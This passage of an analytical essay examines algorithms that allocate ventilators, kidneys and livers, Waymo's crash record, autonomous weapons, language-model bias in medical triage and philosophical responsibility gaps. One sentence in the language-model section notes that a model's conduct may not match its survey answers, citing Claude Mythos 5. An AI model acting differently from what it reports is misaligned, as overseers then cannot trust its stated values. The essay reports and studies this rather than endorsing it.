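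In one survey by Savulescu's team, 107 of 109 people chose to rescue five people rather than one. The other two chose to toss a coin, as Taurek would. Utilitarians would also save the five, as would a self-interested person behind a veil of ignorance. Savulescu concludes that saving the larger number is a highly plausible policy. He says that Harris's egalitarianism, like Taurek's view, requires a coin toss, although Harris wrote in 1987 that a health service should save as many lives as it can.

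Savulescu and his colleague Dominic Wilkinson made saving the most lives the compulsory first stage of their ventilator algorithm, which favours patients with good chances of survival and short expected stays. If there are still too few ventilators, a society can add further stages, such as a lottery or priority for the young, and could use public values to choose between them. The procedure is a decision tree, so critics can identify the step they would change.

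Savulescu admits that it is not clear how to decide whether a theory or a public intuition should give way. This gap is serious because his surveys also found that people preferred to save patients without disabilities. Despite this preference, he sees a strong argument for giving blind, deaf or paralysed patients equal consideration, and he leaves many other disabilities in a "grey zone". His views are defensible, but the method needs somebody to filter public opinion, and it does not specify why that should be him or anyone else.

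### The Moral Machine

Savulescu also relied on the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018. Players saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it would kill. The groups differed in features such as number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status. In some cases the car had to swerve, or some of the pedestrians were crossing illegally. The game collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though this last preference was much weaker in many East Asian countries.

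The players of the game were volunteers, many of them young men, and they knew exactly who would die. Real software has to work with probabilities, so the results fell far short of a specification for how a car should behave.

According to Savulescu, Harris called the work "useless" and thought it "outrageous in the extreme" that mere preferences might determine who dies. Harris held that solving a dilemma means weighing the considerations on each side and giving morally persuasive reasons for the outcome, which counting clicks does not do. Savulescu agrees that preferences need ethical support, but replies that philosophers disagree about which moral theory is right, so theory alone cannot settle policy in a democracy either.

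German law shows that an authorised rule can contradict a measured preference. Parliament forbade self-driving cars to weight lives by personal characteristics, so a car in Germany may not act on the game's third-strongest preference. Far more people played the game than sit in parliament, but nobody had elected the players or could hold them to account.

### Learning who should get a kidney

A surgeon once told the ethicists Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg that he had been woken at 3 a.m. to choose which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He had a few minutes, no time to review their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a program that would tell such a surgeon what he would choose if he were rested, informed and impartial. They would build it in five steps:

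1. Ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney.
2. Remove vague and duplicate answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the list with new participants.
3. Show people pairs of patients whose features conflict, and let them choose one or toss a coin.
4. Train a model to predict each person's choices from those features.
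5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias, for instance by measuring how choices change when people learn more.

In early surveys, most participants agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not matter when choosing between patients, and that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should. Most also wanted to take smoking and heavy drinking into account, even if they happened before the diagnosis. They disagreed about criminal records and dependants. Because the model uses features that people named, it is often possible to see why it favours a patient.

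Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the general method "artificial improved democracy", but they leave the decision with the doctor. If the program's answer differs from the surgeon's, the surgeon has a reason to reconsider or call a colleague.

People sometimes judge the same case differently on different days. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a study involving Sinnott-Armstrong, measured how often. Participants answered the same questions about which patient should receive a kidney in ten sessions over about two weeks, and on controversial cases they changed their answers roughly 10 to 18 percent of the time. Changes were more common when people found the choice difficult. A model trained on one session may therefore reflect a temporary judgment, and it is least reliable in difficult cases, where a surgeon most wants help.

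The corrections also cause a political problem. If people penalise drinkers less after reading about addiction, the researchers can say the informed answer is closer to people's real values. If people still penalise drinkers, somebody must decide whether that reflects a value or a prejudice. The "improved" public never votes, so it cannot object to the answer researchers give on its behalf.

### Fair triage and machine deciders in surveys

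In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) asked 1,998 people in Europe and North America to allocate a ventilator. Each participant saw ten pairs of patients with randomly combined features, which lets researchers estimate each feature's effect separately. For the last five pairs, participants could also choose a lottery.

| Feature of the patient | Change in the chance of getting the ventilator |
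|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival instead of 20% | +29.9 points |
| Aged 75 instead of 25 | −28.3 points |
| Has children | +9.4 points |
| Is vaccinated | +7.7 points |
| Does volunteer work | +3.8 points |
| Is overweight | −3 points |
| Has a disability | −1 point (not statistically significant) |
| Is already on the ventilator | No effect |

Participants chose the lottery for 20.3 percent of the pairs, and 61.6 percent of participants chose it at least once. Yet they rated it the least fair of eight general procedures, at 2.4 out of 6. Many people who reject lotteries as a policy therefore still want one for particular patients. This finding does not contradict Savulescu's survey, in which the coin would have decided between saving one life and saving five.

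The two sets of results do differ on disability. Keßler and Krumpal listed each patient's chance of survival separately, which may have stopped participants from treating disability as a sign of poor prognosis. If a small change in the design can make a preference against disabled people nearly disappear, legislatures should not treat either result as the public's settled view.

Researchers have also studied whether people would let a machine decide at all. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) that Americans disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decision turned out well. They objected less if the machine only advised a person. Rahimzadeh and colleagues point to evidence that such attitudes depend strongly on how much people trust the human system. For example, a patient who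 expects doctors to treat her unfairly may welcome a program that others find cold.

Acceptance can result from injustice. If members of a minority prefer the software because hospital staff have treated them badly, their support is better evidence of that treatment than of the vendor's right to rank patients. Aversion is no better a test of legitimacy, since people may dislike a properly authorised system they have never seen at work.

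### What a majority cannot authorise

Turning public preferences into software can harm minorities even when the preferences are mild. Suppose people choose between two patients who differ only in weight, and pick the heavier one 47 times out of 100. They are almost indifferent, but a program that always follows the majority will reject the heavier patient in every close case like this.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a related problem for software that learns from many people's choices. If those choices depend on circumstances missing from the model's data, a common learning method in effect scores options by their rank and adds up the scores. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer rule X to rule Y, but X would leave another ten without treatment. X wins because rankings do not record how much anyone stands to lose. Nowak's own model, which is meant to help distribute humanitarian aid, learns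 several sets of weights so that different cultures' values are not averaged together. It builds a queue for human review and may not reject anyone itself. So far, Nowak has trained it only on an invented population. Even with real data, separate weights would show the disagreement but not whose weights to use.

Majority voting has the same weakness. It is unclear how far a collective decision binds those who voted against it, which Hershovitz calls the "problem of losers". Losers in ordinary politics can campaign for the next election, but a patient who loses a ventilator will probably die before then. Lazar's argument implies one limit on what a majority may decide. If democracy derives its authority from treating citizens as equals, a majority cannot use that authority to declare that disabled citizens' lives count for less. Courts and constitutional rights can enforce this limit, which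 is partly why Germany's judges could strike down a law on hijacked aircraft that an elected parliament had passed.

Some of the people at risk never had a vote. Children depend on adults to represent them in decisions about triage, and tourists cross streets among cars whose rules they did not help make. With autonomous weapons, nearly everyone in danger may be outside the public that gave permission. A state's voters can authorise their army to buy such a weapon and punish the minister who misuses it, but they cannot consent for foreign villagers near its targets. A treaty could give the villagers' government a say, though that would mean little to them if they had no say in their government.

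## Whether algorithms save more lives, and whose

The utilitarian case for letting algorithms make these decisions rests on the claim that they would save more patients and pedestrians than humans would, and kill fewer villagers near military targets. Those villagers have an interest in how many of them an army's weapons kill, even if they never get a say in which weapons it uses. The evidence that algorithms would save more lives is strong for one company's driverless taxis and suggestive for liver transplants in Britain. For ventilators it comes only from simulations, and for weapons there is almost none.

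### Ventilators

Hospitals cannot ethically test rationing rules on real patients, so researchers test them on old records. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* used 3,707 admissions to a hospital system around Rochester, New York, in 2020 and 2021. The simulation randomly paired patients and gave each pair one ventilator. A rule determined who got it, and the researchers assumed that the other patient died. All the patients had actually received ventilators, so the researchers knew whether the chosen one had survived.

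The table shows how many more lives and life-years each rule saved than a lottery. The last three columns show lives per 1,000 patients in each group.

| Rule | Lives per 1,000 patients | Life-years per 1,000 patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year age bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado (organ failure, chronic illness and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
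| Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 842 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York (three SOFA bands) | 13.1 | 409 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland (SOFA bands and severe chronic illness) | 8.5 | 423 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

The simplest formula, ranking patients by age, did best. It ignores how ill patients are, but age predicted survival well. Among patients under 25, 93 percent left hospital alive, compared with 50 percent of those over 85. New York's rule did little better than a lottery because its top band contained 86 percent of the patients. In about three-quarters of pairs, both patients were in that band and the rule chose between them at random.

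Even the age rule is a crude guide to who will survive. If each pair of patients had one ventilator between them, choosing with perfect knowledge of who would survive would save about 100 more patients per 1,000 than a lottery. The age rule would save 29 more than a lottery.

The differences by race follow partly from age, since the White patients were on average 64 years old, the Black patients 56 and the Hispanic patients 53. In a group of 1,000 patients like these, switching from New York's rule to the age rule would save about 13 more Black patients and five more Hispanic patients, but about seven more White patients would die. The switch may well be worth making despite those deaths. The paper describes New York's more equal results as "levelling down", because the other rules save many more Black and Hispanic patients with little loss to White ones. But levelling down benefits nobody,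 and New York's rule does benefit White patients.

In earlier simulations, such rules disadvantaged Black patients. The Rochester researchers suspect that their hospitals are unusual, because sicker Black patients may have gone to the area's other hospital system. The age rule might therefore not have the same racial effects in Chicago.

When there is one ventilator for every two patients, the rules differ most in how many lives they save. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the age rule saves only five more lives per 1,000 than a lottery, and about three more than New York's rule. The age and Colorado rules save more lives than the others at every level of shortage, but a hospital with a small shortage could reasonably choose a rule its patients understand over one that saves slightly more of them.

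The Rochester simulation also leaves out taking patients off ventilators, which most real policies allow. The framework that Walsh and colleagues published in May 2026 includes it. It uses the records of 2,365 patients from a New York City health system that had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. Once 250 are in use, a simulated triage team decides every morning who gets a ventilator and who keeps one, though some rules reassess each patient only every few days. The researchers ran each of the eight rules 10,000 times and have published the method but not yet the survival figures. Those figures should show how many patients who in fact recovered would have lost their ventilators under each rule.

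Both simulations compare rules with other rules, such as a lottery or first come, first served. Neither includes doctors who use their own judgement, so neither can show that a formula saves more lives than those doctors would.

### Livers

British liver transplants come closer to a real test, because an algorithm replaced a human decision. Before March 2018, a donor's liver went first to the local transplant centre, where doctors gave it to a suitable patient in the greatest need. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in Britain, a liver from a donor who dies by brain death now goes to the patient anywhere in the country whose life it should extend the most. Centres still allocate livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

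The algorithm calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains. The score is

∫₀⁵ W(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ N(t) dt

where W(t) is the patient's chance of being alive t years from now with the transplant, and N(t) is the chance without it. Each integral is the number of years the patient can expect to live out of the next five. The score is the difference between them, so it can never exceed five years, however long the patient would live afterwards.

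The limit can reverse the order of two patients, as in this invented example.

| Expected years of life | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| In the next five years, with the transplant | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| In the next five years, without it | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| **Score** | **1.2** | **2.3** |
| Over a lifetime, with the transplant | 38 | 14 |
| Over a lifetime, without it | 6 | 3 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **32** | **11** |

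The older patient gets the liver because she is more likely to die soon without it. The younger patient would gain nearly three times as many years from it, but most of those years fall outside the period the scheme counts. A scheme meant to maximise life-years can therefore favour older patients, even though Singer's argument for counting life-years favours the young.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, explains that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data. It quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the score rises with age and that some older patients too well to meet the usual minimum for joining the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan,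 Wang and colleagues, concludes that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they become. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives.

There is some evidence that ranking patients by benefit saves more lives. Before the scheme began, its designers simulated several ways of allocating livers. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most life-years in the simulation. Deaths on the list fell in the scheme's first two years. They also became more equal across age groups as livers shifted from younger to older patients. Longer waits for younger patients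 therefore do not prove that younger patients became more likely to die than older ones.

Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has varied between 6 and 12 percent. Survival in the year after a transplant has not changed significantly. COVID-19 disrupted transplants for part of this time and several centres closed temporarily, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the algorithm's effect.

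NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the score since 2018. It updated the survival estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped taking into account whether a patient was in hospital. It also adjusted the scheme after an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. In 2025 it asked patients for their views as part of a review. The British Liver Trust said the review would assess whether the scheme should continue in its current form. The five-year limit was still in place in April 2025, when the patient groups asked for more weight on later years and for independent review of the calculation.

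They also wanted the score to include quality of life. One patient had itched so badly, day and night, that she could barely sleep or work, but the survival score does not handle her condition well. The scheme keeps a separate list for such conditions and randomly assigns it about one in ten of the livers available to non-emergency patients. This is a sensible fix, though someone had to decide what the right share was.

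### Driverless cars

The best evidence concerns Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while its cars were in about three. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are about 1,024 and 183.

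People outside the cars benefit too. Waymo's cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists. This should partly reassure Singer and Tse, who feared that companies would protect passengers at the expense of everyone else. But Waymo does not break the results down by pedestrians' skin colour or age, so they cannot resolve the concern that the software detects some people less well than others.

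Waymo published these comparisons itself, but other researchers can check the crash reports and mileage. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which takes the human rates from police and mileage records. Waymo adjusts these rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because people do not report every crash.

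The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

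These figures do not show that driverless cars in general are safer. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that other American companies must report crashes but do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways, where its cars have driven little so far.

Deaths are a separate problem because they are so rare. The journalist David Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Two crashes are far too few to compare Waymo with American drivers, who average about one death per 80 million miles. Simple division makes Waymo look worse, but the two crashes are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 450 percent of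 the human average. In August 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) described another death, in which a different vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks a clear comparison of deaths will take about two billion miles.

Koopman also points out that Waymo's cars in California are empty for about half their mileage, so they have fewer occupants to injure. This matters less than it seems, because the reductions are also large for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's cars also had 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

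Empty miles matter more for the total number of injuries, since they add traffic. Waymo's injury crash rate per mile is about 18 percent of the human rate, so its cars reduce injuries if each mile they drive replaces more than about 0.18 miles of human driving. A trip easily meets that condition if the passenger would otherwise have driven the same route, even if the taxi drives an equal distance empty to collect her. It doesn't meet the condition if she would otherwise have walked or taken a train, because it then replaces no driving. Waymo uses the wrong test when it argues that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80 percent before its service caused more crashes than it prevented.

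A 2017 model from RAND, an American research institute, has shaped much of this debate. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Waiting led to more deaths in almost all the futures they modelled, in many cases over half a million more over several decades. The model supported the argument for early deployment, but it relied on assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and spread. Waymo largely no longer faces this choice, because its cars already have over 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they operate. The choice still matters for newer companies, and for Waymo on motorways and in snow.

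### Weapons

Testing Arkin's prediction would require comparing the number of civilians that autonomous weapons kill with the number that soldiers kill in similar attacks. No public count of either exists. Armies rarely reveal which weapons chose their own targets in a given attack, and investigators usually cannot tell from the wreckage.

Even the best-known report offers little evidence. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had been used against retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether the drones had chosen any targets themselves or killed anyone. A confirmed killing would still not have shown how often such drones hit the wrong person.

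There is more information about software that recommends targets to people. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army used it knowing it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. They said commanders had permitted strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. The army denied using a system that identifies terrorists, and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, the number of civilian deaths depended heavily on limits that people set, and strikes based on a more accurate program could still have killed thousands of bystanders under the same limits.

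The human record is uncertain as well. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five strikes by the American-led coalition had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. A new weapon would face an almost impossible standard if it were compared with the official figures, but even a fairly careless one could look good compared with the journalists' figures.

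Even with better counts, the comparison would be skewed if armies used each weapon in different places. If commanders send autonomous drones against tanks in open desert and soldiers into crowded towns, the drones will kill fewer civilians even if they are worse at recognising them. A useful comparison would match attacks by terrain, target and the number of people nearby. Armies could make some of these comparisons in exercises with dummy targets, though it is hard to imitate an enemy who hides among civilians or jams sensors.

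### Language models

A language model that ranks patients could make mistakes that depend on who the patient is. Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang and colleagues tested for this in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases and changed only personal details about the patient, such as race, income or housing. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors thought appropriate. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as rich.

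Some of the differences are hard to interpret. The models more often sent patients described as Black or homeless to urgent care, which could save lives or waste a bed that someone else needed. A homeless patient may also need to be seen sooner, because there may be nobody to notice if he gets worse. The difference in scans is easier to interpret, since wealth does not affect whether an injured patient needs one.

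In a 2026 study, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, 60 medical cases in 16 versions each. In 52 percent of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. This is a more basic problem than racial bias, and a hospital that checked only for racial bias would have missed it. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, though the study could not rule out differences large enough to matter. In borderline cases, the advice shifted when the message said that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor.

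In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure how much models value different people's lives. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or a different number in another. From these choices, they estimated how much each model valued each outcome, and how many people from one country it treated as equal to one person from another. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

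That figure is much less reliable than it sounds. Mazeika and colleagues forced the model to choose between two outcomes. When Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell added a no-preference option, GPT-4o mostly chose it, and the apparent ranking of countries largely disappeared. Someone forced to choose between two identical cups may usually take the left one without valuing it more.

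Converting choices into a ratio can also exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose the fitted value of saving n people is a · ln(n), plus a bonus of 0.7 if they are Japanese. If a is 1, one Japanese life equals about two American lives (e^0.7). If the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices and a is only 0.3, the same bonus makes one Japanese life equal about ten American lives (e^(0.7/0.3)). The ratio is then large mostly because a is small, which would be a serious fault in triage but a different fault from favoring one nationality.

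Such choices also don't show how a model would rank two patients with full medical records. The model's conduct may not match its answers, as with Claude Mythos 5, so a model that treats everyone equally in a questionnaire might not do so on a ward. The reverse is also possible. A hospital would learn more by giving the model past cases from the hospital's own records, changing the patients' identities and checking whether the ranking changes.

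### What a fair comparison needs

The right human baseline depends on the decision. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. That baseline suits a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because those people are on its roads. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a taxi should compare its risk with her own, which is lower than average, though she may overestimate her skill. For triage, the alternative to software is a tired doctor with whatever guidance the hospital already has. Researchers could give doctors and software the same old cases, without the outcomes, and count how many of the patients chosen by each had survived.

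Even car crashes are hard to count accurately. According to IIHS, people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, while driverless car companies have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't. A comparison that ignores this difference could make driverless cars look far more dangerous than they are.

Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose software cuts deaths in a hospital from 100 to 80 a year, but deaths among patients with a rare disease rise from two to ten. A utilitarian may still approve, while others may want a formula that gives extra weight to whoever is worst off. Neither can judge unless the hospital publishes both figures. The evidence is weakest for small groups, where two deaths can become four by chance, so a hospital may need to pool its results with others to tell whether the software is at fault.

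A software fault can also affect a whole fleet at once, unlike a human driver's mistake, which affects one car. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major junctions. In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The company recalled its software that December, but the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents from January 2026. In one of them, six vehicles passed the same bus, including some driven by humans.

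Britain's liver scheme had a similar fault in September 2019, when an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change that affected which patients appeared on the liver list. Staff removed it after eight days. Using several different programs would not necessarily prevent such failures. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong.

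A good record is weak evidence against failures of this kind. If a fleet has a 1 percent chance each year of installing an update that kills 5,000 people, it will cause 50 deaths a year on average. Yet it has an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without such a disaster, and all that time it will look safer than it is. Koopman suggests that companies should restart their safety count after every major update, because the old miles reveal little about how safe the new software is. Waiting for proof about deaths each time would be too strict, since driving two billion miles at five million miles a week would take almost eight years. A company could install each update in a few cars first and watch for minor crashes, which are common enough to reveal many faults within weeks, before updating the rest of the fleet.

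## Human control and responsibility for the outcome

When a company tests an update in a few cars, someone has to look at the minor crashes and decide whether the rest of the fleet should get the update. People want this person to catch mistakes and answer for the result. They may also want her to treat those at risk with respect.

Human oversight can correct errors, make someone answer for the outcome, or show respect to the people affected, and it can do one of these without the others. An engineer who stops a bad update corrects an error but knows nothing about the pedestrians she protects. A minister who resigns after a scandal answers for it without correcting anything. A doctor who explains a triage rule to the man it excluded, and stays with him, shows him respect even if she could not change the result. A hospital that promises "human oversight" should therefore specify which of these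 it means, because they take different amounts of staff time. Checking one case in twenty may be enough to find a repeated error, but treating every patient with respect takes somebody's time for every patient.

### How a responsibility gap arises

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could predict its behaviour and influence it. A manufacturer who sells a badly wired drill meets this condition, and so does a builder who ignores the manual. But some machines keep learning after they are sold, in ways the maker cannot foresee and the owner cannot see. Matthias argued that if such a machine hurts someone, neither the maker nor the owner had enough control to deserve the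 blame.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow's argument about the aircraft runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight a war with a weapon unless somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
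2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, because an autonomous system is meant to make choices they did not make for it.
3. The officer who launched it is not responsible, because her orders did not determine which people it attacked.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

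Steps 2 and 3 are too quick. The owner of a vicious dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible for the bite if he lets it loose in a playground. Likewise, an officer who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks people who are surrendering is reckless if she launches it where soldiers are likely to surrender. If she should have known and didn't, she is negligent.

Even when an officer has good reason to use an autonomous weapon, nobody may be to blame for some of its mistakes. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong people in 20 of every 1,000 attacks, and a well-tested weapon does so in five. An officer chooses the weapon for that reason, and it attacks the wrong people. She foresaw the risk, but taking it was reasonable, so she was neither reckless nor negligent. Simpson and Müller, who defend some autonomous weapons, argue that engineers build every technology to some standard of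 reliability, and that sometimes nobody is to blame when a product that meets a reasonable standard fails. That seems right about blame, but it still leaves the victims' families with nobody to hold to account.

### Accepting, sharing and imposing responsibility

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The head of Volvo made a similar promise in 2015, saying the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself.

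Such a promise can create duties to pay, explain or resign, but it can't create guilt. If a father promises to pay for anything his son breaks and the son breaks a neighbour's window, the father owes the neighbour a new one, but he isn't guilty of breaking it. A general who has promised to answer for a weapon has a strong reason to test it properly, but senior people may pass the duty to a subordinate who cannot refuse.

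Eggert also questions the natural reason for making someone accept responsibility for a machine, which is that he benefits from it, as the owner of a self-driving car does. That principle usually applies to people who have benefited unjustly. If the main benefit of the car is that fewer people die, pedestrians benefit too, and it is less clear why the owner alone should be responsible.

Another approach is to share responsibility. Dozens of people may work on a triage program, and each may make a choice that looks harmless on its own. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in *Faultless Responsibility* (2016) that everyone in such a network should be held responsible for its results by default, whatever they intended, so that they all have a reason to improve it. This may prevent harm, but it can be unfair to a junior programmer who warned of a problem and was ignored. It is often better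 to hold the company responsible, even when no employee did anything very wrong, because the company can change its procedures and pay damages.

Lawmakers can also impose strict liability, which requires someone to pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. A revised European directive on product liability extends this to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must still show that the product was defective, although a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A self-driving car that kills someone might not count as defective if it is much safer than any human driver.

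A compensation fund can pay victims' families without requiring them to prove anything about the software. The United States has a similar fund for people injured by vaccines, which it finances with a small tax on each dose. If a fleet of one million driverless cars killed 20 people a year and each family received $5 million, an annual levy of $100 per car would cover the payments. The families would still have no one to blame, and John Danaher warned in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who want someone to punish may then pick a scapegoat.

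### Would a gap ever be welcome?

Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are good. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody or sacrifices something of great value, so even the best decision leaves a reason for regret. A doctor faces such a choice when two patients have equally strong claims to the only ventilator.

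Danaher describes three ways to cope with tragic choices. People can pretend that the choice is not tragic, for instance by insisting that the formula has found the right answer. They can make someone take responsibility for it, which is honest but may burden that person with guilt and other people's anger over a decision nobody could have made well. Or they can delegate it, either to another person, who then bears the burden, or to a machine, which bears none. Danaher thinks this relief should count in favour of delegating to a machine, but that it does not always justify doing so, since each way of coping has drawbacks.

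Eggert's remark that some things should be difficult suggests that a doctor's distress may be part of taking both patients seriously, and that it may make her press the hospital to buy more ventilators. Danaher can answer that this places a heavy burden on one doctor. But his argument works best when the patients have equal claims to a ventilator, and then tossing a coin would relieve the doctor just as well as a machine. If the claims are unequal, the machine is applying somebody's view of which is stronger, and that person should answer for it. Accepting a responsibility gap can also hide earlier decisions. If the deaths are treated as a tragedy for which nobody was responsible, a minister who cut the budget for ventilators could escape blame.

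Eggert discusses a conflict between reducing harm and providing redress. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city, with someone responsible for each death, while driverless cars would kill 60, with nobody responsible. She accepts that redress has value of its own, which would be a reason to keep the human drivers if the death tolls were equal. But she finds it fetishistic to prefer 100 deaths to 60 so that more families have someone to blame. She argues that redress matters only because the deaths violate rights, so preventing those violations must come first.

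She does not claim this settles every case, and she points out that the 60 who die need not be among the original 100, since some would have been safe among human drivers. A cyclist's widow could accept that the cars save lives overall and still think the city owes her something for changing who dies. The compensation fund would meet part of that claim without giving up the 40 lives saved.

### Tracking and tracing

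Many governments and campaigners say that weapons must remain under meaningful human control, a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 popularised from 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) defines it philosophically, using two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
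- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to press a button, so even a designer who is far away may have control in this sense. A person who approves every decision without understanding it does not have this kind of control.

Gilbert's syndrome is a harmless inherited condition that raises bilirubin in the blood, which the SOFA score treats as a sign of liver failure. If a patient with the syndrome has 6 points for organs that are failing and 2 more for his bilirubin, his total of 8 moves him from the first priority group to the second under New York's guidelines. The score then fails to track the doctors' reason for using it, which is to identify people who are likely to die, because his bilirubin has no bearing on whether he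 will.

It is also doubtful that the tracing condition is met. The attending doctor may know about the syndrome but does not assign the priority, and the triage officer assigns it without meeting the patient. One could trace the outcome to the people who wrote the guidelines if they knew that blood tests can mislead and accepted the risk. It would be better to let the attending doctor mark the result as harmless and then require the officer to recalculate. This would meet both conditions without adding anyone to the process.

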